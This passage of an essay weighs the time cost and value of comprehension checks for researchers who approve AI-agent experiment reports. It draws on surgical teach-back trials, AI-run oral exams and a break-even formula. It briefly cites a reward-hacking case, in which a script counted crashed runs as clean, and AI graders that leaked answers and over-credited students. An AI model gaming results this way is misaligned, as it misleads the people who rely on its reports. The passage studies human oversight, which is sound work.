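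To separate them, a laboratory needs to audit people whose understanding it already knows, such as volunteers who have read only a summary. If 12 of 20 volunteers failed, the audit would catch an estimated 60% of people who don't understand, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. A second group could redo an analysis from the raw logs before their audit, and their failure rate would be an estimate of the rate of false holds. Real approvers who half understand their work would probably be harder to catch than volunteers who have read only a summary.

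### A trial that could settle the question

Known groups can measure detection, but they can't show whether a check leads to better decisions about real results. That requires planted flaws and random assignment. A trial could work like this:

1. Researchers who play no part in designing the check collect finished experiments that other people have already verified. They plant one flaw in some of the reports, such as counting crashed runs as clean, and leave the others unchanged. The flaw is visible in the script or the logs but not in the summary.
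2. Software randomly assigns each approval to the usual sign-off, to a comprehension check, or to the same amount of extra time with the logs and no questions.
3. The laboratory records which flawed reports the approvers reject, and which sound reports they reject by mistake.
4. Examiners then interview the approvers about the work, without knowing who took the check or how they did. The laboratory compares the examiners' judgements with the check's results to estimate false passes and false holds.

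How close a flaw is to the check's questions matters too. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment on AI models that ask clarifying questions. Every participant received one AI answer that followed all the instructions and two that each broke one instruction. In the group that received clarifying questions, one of the mistakes concerned something the AI had asked about and the other didn't. A sign-off trial could likewise plant some flaws close to the check's questions and others far from them. The explain-back experiment couldn't make this comparison because its only planted flaw was so close to the gate's question.

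| Result of the trial | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Approvers with the check reject more flawed reports and no more sound ones | The check improves their judgement |
| They reject more of both | The check makes them more suspicious |
| They find more flaws only near the questions | The questions act as hints |
| Extra time works as well as the check | The time helps, and the questions add little |

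Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If approvers found 30% of the flaws without a check and 45% with one, the trial would need about 165 flawed reports in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and more if each researcher handled several reports. If only one report in twenty contained a planted flaw, the two groups would need about 6,600 approvals in total. Special sessions in which half the reports were flawed would need far fewer approvals, but approvers would probably look harder than they do in their usual work.

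To measure deterrence, the laboratory should assign whole teams to one of two groups, tell one group that auditors may question its members, and compare how often each group opens the script and logs before signing. If the same researcher sometimes faces a check and sometimes doesn't, expecting a check may make them more careful every time, and comparing their checked and unchecked approvals would miss part of the benefit.

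Planted flaws also carry a risk, because a missed one looks like an ordinary approved result and could influence the next model. Someone outside the approving teams would have to keep a list of the planted flaws and withdraw each flawed report as soon as an approver signed it.

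## What do checks cost in time, and when is the cost worth paying?

The comprehension audit is by far the most time-consuming of the checks, though the hours given here are forecasts because nobody has run one. Bodkin and colleagues expect their pilot of 22 audits to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff time. That is about 52 hours per audit, including about 45 for the auditors. Staff would spend six of the remaining seven hours in the meeting, which four of them would attend for 90 minutes each.

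In the pilot, two auditors work full-time for about three months. They spend the first two weeks learning the laboratory's systems, then complete about two audits a week between them. Excluding those two weeks, each audit takes about 40 auditor hours, so an audit in a permanent programme should take slightly fewer auditor hours than one in the pilot. The forecast leaves out the staff time needed to train the auditors and give them access. It also allows only a few hours for dealing with a failed audit, which is reasonable for a pilot that can't pause anything but too low for a programme that can.

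The explain-back gate takes much less time than an audit. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, it made building the application take 34% longer, adding about two minutes each time a participant met it. But the application took only about an hour to build, while an audit can cover hundreds of agent runs, so the difference is smaller in proportion to the work.

### Repeating it back before surgery

Hospitals have tested a similar check. A patient's signature on a consent form is supposed to mean that they understand the operation they are agreeing to. In "repeat back", also called "teach-back", the patient explains the operation in their own words before signing, and the clinician corrects any mistakes.

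The largest trial, *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (Fink, Prochazka and colleagues, 2010), randomly assigned 575 patients at seven US veterans' medical centres to either repeat back or the usual computer-based consent. Repeat back took 2.6 minutes longer. Patients who did it scored 71.4% on a comprehension test, compared with 68.2% for the others (p = 0.03). The test had about 25 questions, so the difference was a little less than one correct answer.

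In *Patient Perceptions of Surgical Informed Consent* (Prochazka, Fink and colleagues, 2014), patients could not sign until they had satisfactorily expressed the key points. Those who passed still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong immediately afterwards. Some questions probably went beyond the key points, but a laboratory shouldn't expect a two-minute check like this to produce thorough understanding.

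A smaller trial found a similar increase in time. In *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and colleagues, 2022), 34 volunteers played patients about to have their gallbladders removed. Teach-back lengthened the conversation from 6.4 to 8.8 minutes and raised the average score on a ten-question quiz from 7.4 to 8.4. Only five people correctly answered that changes in bowel habits are common after the operation, and all five had done teach-back.

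A longer check can achieve much more. In a Finnish trial, patients awaiting spinal surgery took a 27-question test, received their corrected answers and then discussed them with a nurse by phone. This added about 21 minutes. When they arrived at the hospital, they averaged 21.6 correct answers, against 15.4 in the comparison group, and they were still ahead six months later. The later minutes of a check may therefore be more productive than the first few, although the trials used different tests and patients.

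People also skip checks that nobody enforces. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) describes a study of junior doctors who believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but used it only 2.5% of the time. Training raised actual use to 53%. A voluntary check on research might seem to take little time because few people do it.

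Hospitals have also saved time on the explanation itself. In *Video‐Assisted Versus Conventional Surgical Informed Consent in Visceral Surgery*, a video shortened the median consultation by 6.6 minutes before gallbladder removal and 8.6 minutes before colon surgery. The trial detected no difference in how well patients said they understood, but self-reports are weak evidence of understanding, for patients as for approvers. A laboratory could similarly let an AI tutor give the explanation and save its experts' time for the check.

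### Oral examinations run by AI

Universities have begun to replace human examiners with AI. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a voice AI that examined 73 business students at New York University about their own projects and a case study. Many students had submitted good written work but couldn't explain a single decision in it when questioned in class. Ipeirotis told Fortune (2026) that the exam was partly meant to answer the question "Did you outsource everything to AI?"

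The examinations averaged 22 minutes in the first term and 30 in the second. Three language models then graded each transcript independently, read each other's assessments and revised their own. Grading cost less than a dollar per student, and a half-hour examination would cost about $3.40 with the voice service at full price. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders would have cost about $750 for the first 36 students, or $21 each. Writing the questions and grading rubric for a new examination took four to eight hours.

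In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) ran typed examinations for a class of eleven at the University of Illinois. The median examination lasted 19 to 30 minutes, depending on the assignment, and the median cost was $0.27. For comparison, they cite a course in which human examiners spent 20 hours on 40 students.

| Check | Time for the person being checked | Time for others | Basis |
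|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat back before surgery | 2.6 extra minutes | The same for the clinician | Measured |
| Explain-back gate | About 2 minutes per encounter | None | Measured |
| Oral examination by AI | 19 to 30 minutes | Almost none, apart from setting it up | Measured |
| Oral examination by a person | About 30 minutes | About 30 minutes | Reported for one course |
| Comprehension audit | About 7 hours, shared by four people | About 45 hours | Forecast |

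Automation saves the examiner half an hour, but the person answering still has to spend that long on the check. For sign-off, the answerer's time is the larger expense, since 25 minutes of a researcher's time is worth far more than $3.40.

The examination doesn't always need that long. In the shortest one at New York University, which took nine minutes, the score was 19 out of 20, the highest of all. In the longest, which took 41 minutes, the score was 12. A laboratory could save time by ending the check once an approver has clearly shown they understand.

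Cheap AI examiners can also be too lenient. After the Illinois course ended, Challen and Zilles had a different model regrade 40 attempts from the transcripts. The original AI grader had given 20 of them the top grade, and the second gave it to only two. When students said little, the AI interviewer's follow-up questions sometimes gave away part of the answer, and the grader credited the student with it. Similarly, an approver could pass by saying yes to "So did the script count the crashed runs as clean?" Having a model reread the whole transcript costs very little but doesn't guarantee the right grade. Even the two human instructors agreed exactly on only six of ten transcripts.

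### A rule for deciding

A check is worth its time when what it is likely to save exceeds what it is likely to cost:

h × d × L > c + q × w

- h is the chance that the approval is hollow.
- d is the chance that the check catches a hollow approval.
- L is the expected loss from letting a hollow approval through.
- c is the time the check takes.
- q is the chance that the check holds the approval, rightly or wrongly.
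- w is the extra work that a hold causes.

The last two terms matter because every hold, including a false one, sends someone back to the work.

Suppose a team of five approves 40 AI-produced reports a week and considers a 15-minute check on each. No laboratory has measured the rates, so this example reuses the invented ones from earlier: 30% of approvals are hollow, the check catches 70% of those, and it wrongly holds 10% of the approvals that aren't hollow. The check therefore holds 28% of all approvals. Suppose each hold causes an hour of extra work.

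The checks take 10 hours a week. They also produce about 11 holds, which take another 11 hours, so the total is about 21 hours a week, or 32 minutes per report. The team catches about eight hollow approvals a week this way, which works out to roughly two and a half hours per catch. The checks are worth the time if letting a hollow approval through loses the team more time than that on average.

Most hollow approvals do no harm, because the result happens to be right. Suppose one in ten covers a seriously flawed result, and an approver sent back to the work finds the flaw half the time. Catching a hollow approval would then lead to finding a serious flaw only one time in 20. The check breaks even if a serious flaw would waste about 50 hours of the laboratory's work, or the equivalent in computing.

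This threshold depends heavily on how common hollow approvals are. If only 5% were hollow, a flaw would have to waste about 220 hours for the checks to be worthwhile, because the team would spend most of its checking time on people who understood their work.

### Why audits need higher stakes

Auditing four of the 40 reports would take about 209 hours, more than the whole team works in a week. Outside auditors would work 182 of those hours and staff would work the other 27, which is still more time than checking all 40 reports would take. Even if the audits never missed a hollow approval, they would find only about one a week.

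By the same rule, a perfect audit of a single report breaks even only if a serious flaw would lead to about 3,500 hours of lost work, nearly two years for one person. If the report has already passed the 15-minute check, the threshold rises to about 8,400 hours, because the check has removed most of the hollow approvals.

| Cost of a serious flaw | Expected saving per report from the 15-minute check | Expected saving per report from a perfect audit |
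|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 100 hours | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 10.5 hours | 15 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 105 hours | 150 hours |
| **Cost of the check** | **32 minutes** | **52 hours** |

Neither check is worthwhile for a minor plotting script, where a flaw might waste ten hours. But a flawed change to the recipe for the next model could waste thousands of hours, so the 15-minute check is clearly worthwhile and an audit may be too.

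The comparison is somewhat unfair to audits, because Bodkin and colleagues want to audit whole contributions. If one audit covered ten related reports equally well, the break-even loss from a flaw would fall from 3,500 to 350 hours. The rule also needs a real detection rate, since the 70% figure is invented. A laboratory could estimate it by auditing some people who had just passed the quick check.

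The rule also leaves out deterrence and what a laboratory could learn from looking at wrong answers together. In the first examinations at New York University, students averaged only 1.94 out of 4 on A/B testing. The instructors gave the topic more class time, and the next class averaged 2.70. If many approvers couldn't say how many runs had finished, a laboratory could require every report to state that number.

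### Check everything, a sample, or only what matters?

The checks take 21 hours a week, about a tenth of the team's working time. If agents produced ten times as many reports and the team stayed the same size, checking all of them would take 212 hours a week, more than the 200 hours that the five people work in total. The team would have to shorten the checks or choose which reports to check.

Suppose that a serious flaw would cost 1,000 hours in four of the original 40 reports, and ten hours in the other 36.

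| Policy | Weekly cost | Expected weekly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 40 reports | 21 hours | 46 hours |
| Check four at random | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Check the four consequential ones | 2 hours | 42 hours |

Checking only the consequential reports gives more than 90% of the benefit in a tenth of the time. If output grew tenfold, the team could check all 40 consequential reports in the 21 hours it now needs to check every report.

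It is hard to know which reports are consequential. Length is a poor guide, although some quiz gates use it. The counting script in the reward-hacking example could be a dozen lines long and still influence the next model. It would matter even more if other teams reused it in 50 experiments, which its approvers might not expect. If approvers decide for themselves which reports need a check, they have a reason to call their own work minor.

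Checking a small random sample of the remaining reports would guard against this. If the team checked 10% of them and each researcher approved eight a week, a researcher would have about a 57% chance of facing a check in any given week and would almost certainly face one within a month. That should deter more careless signatures than an audit that most people never face.

Ordinary software should randomly select which reports to check. Ipeirotis and Rizakos told their AI examiner to choose one of eight case studies at random, and it chose the same one in six of the first seven examinations. After they removed that case, it chose one of the remaining cases in 14 of the next 22. Selecting the case in code solved the problem. A model that chose which reports to check could favor some in the same way, and approvers might learn to predict its choices.

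If researchers can direct more agents as the volume of AI work grows, each hour they spend on a check displaces more work, which favours fewer checks. Agents may also make a flawed experiment easier to redo. But they can build many more experiments on a flawed result before anyone notices it, which favours more checks. This last effect could easily outweigh the other two for a training recipe, but probably not for a plot.

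### Would the hours do more good elsewhere?

The main alternative is to spend the time on the work itself. In the reward-hacking example, someone could write an automated test that compares the number of runs started with the number finished. Writing the test might take half an hour, and it would then check every later report without taking anyone's time, whether or not the approver understood the experiment. The company that doubled its output with no rise in the share of changes reverted may have relied on safeguards like this.

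Repeating the analysis is another option. Suppose a tenth of reports are seriously flawed, and a person can redo an analysis from the raw logs in four hours and find 80% of the flaws. Each hour then prevents an average of 2% of the harm from a serious flaw. Under the earlier assumptions, the 15-minute check, including its holds, also prevents about 2% per hour.

If an agent redid the analysis and a person needed only an hour to compare the results, repetition would save about 8% per hour, four times as much as the check. This assumes the agent still finds 80% of the flaws. If it repeated the first agent's mistakes and found only 20%, repetition would save no more per hour than the check.

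Automated tests have a similar weakness, because they find only the problems that someone thought to test for. In the explain-back experiment, the two AI groups did about equally well on the automated tests, but the people who had faced the gate were far more likely to repair the planted fault. A laboratory that looked only at the test scores would have seen no reason to spend time on the gate. The difference in repair rates matters only if a person will have to repair or extend the work, which is less likely for a one-off plot than for a training recipe.

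For routine reports, tests and repetition are a better choice than a comprehension check, because they take little human time and the stakes are too low to justify checking the approver. For the few consequential reports, the laboratory has time for both, and it makes sense to run the tests first so that the approver doesn't spend 15 minutes explaining a result that a script could have rejected. The approver can then concentrate on what the tests don't cover. If an approver discovers while answering that the script counts crashed runs as clean, the team can add a test for that fault so that nobody has to spend time finding it again.
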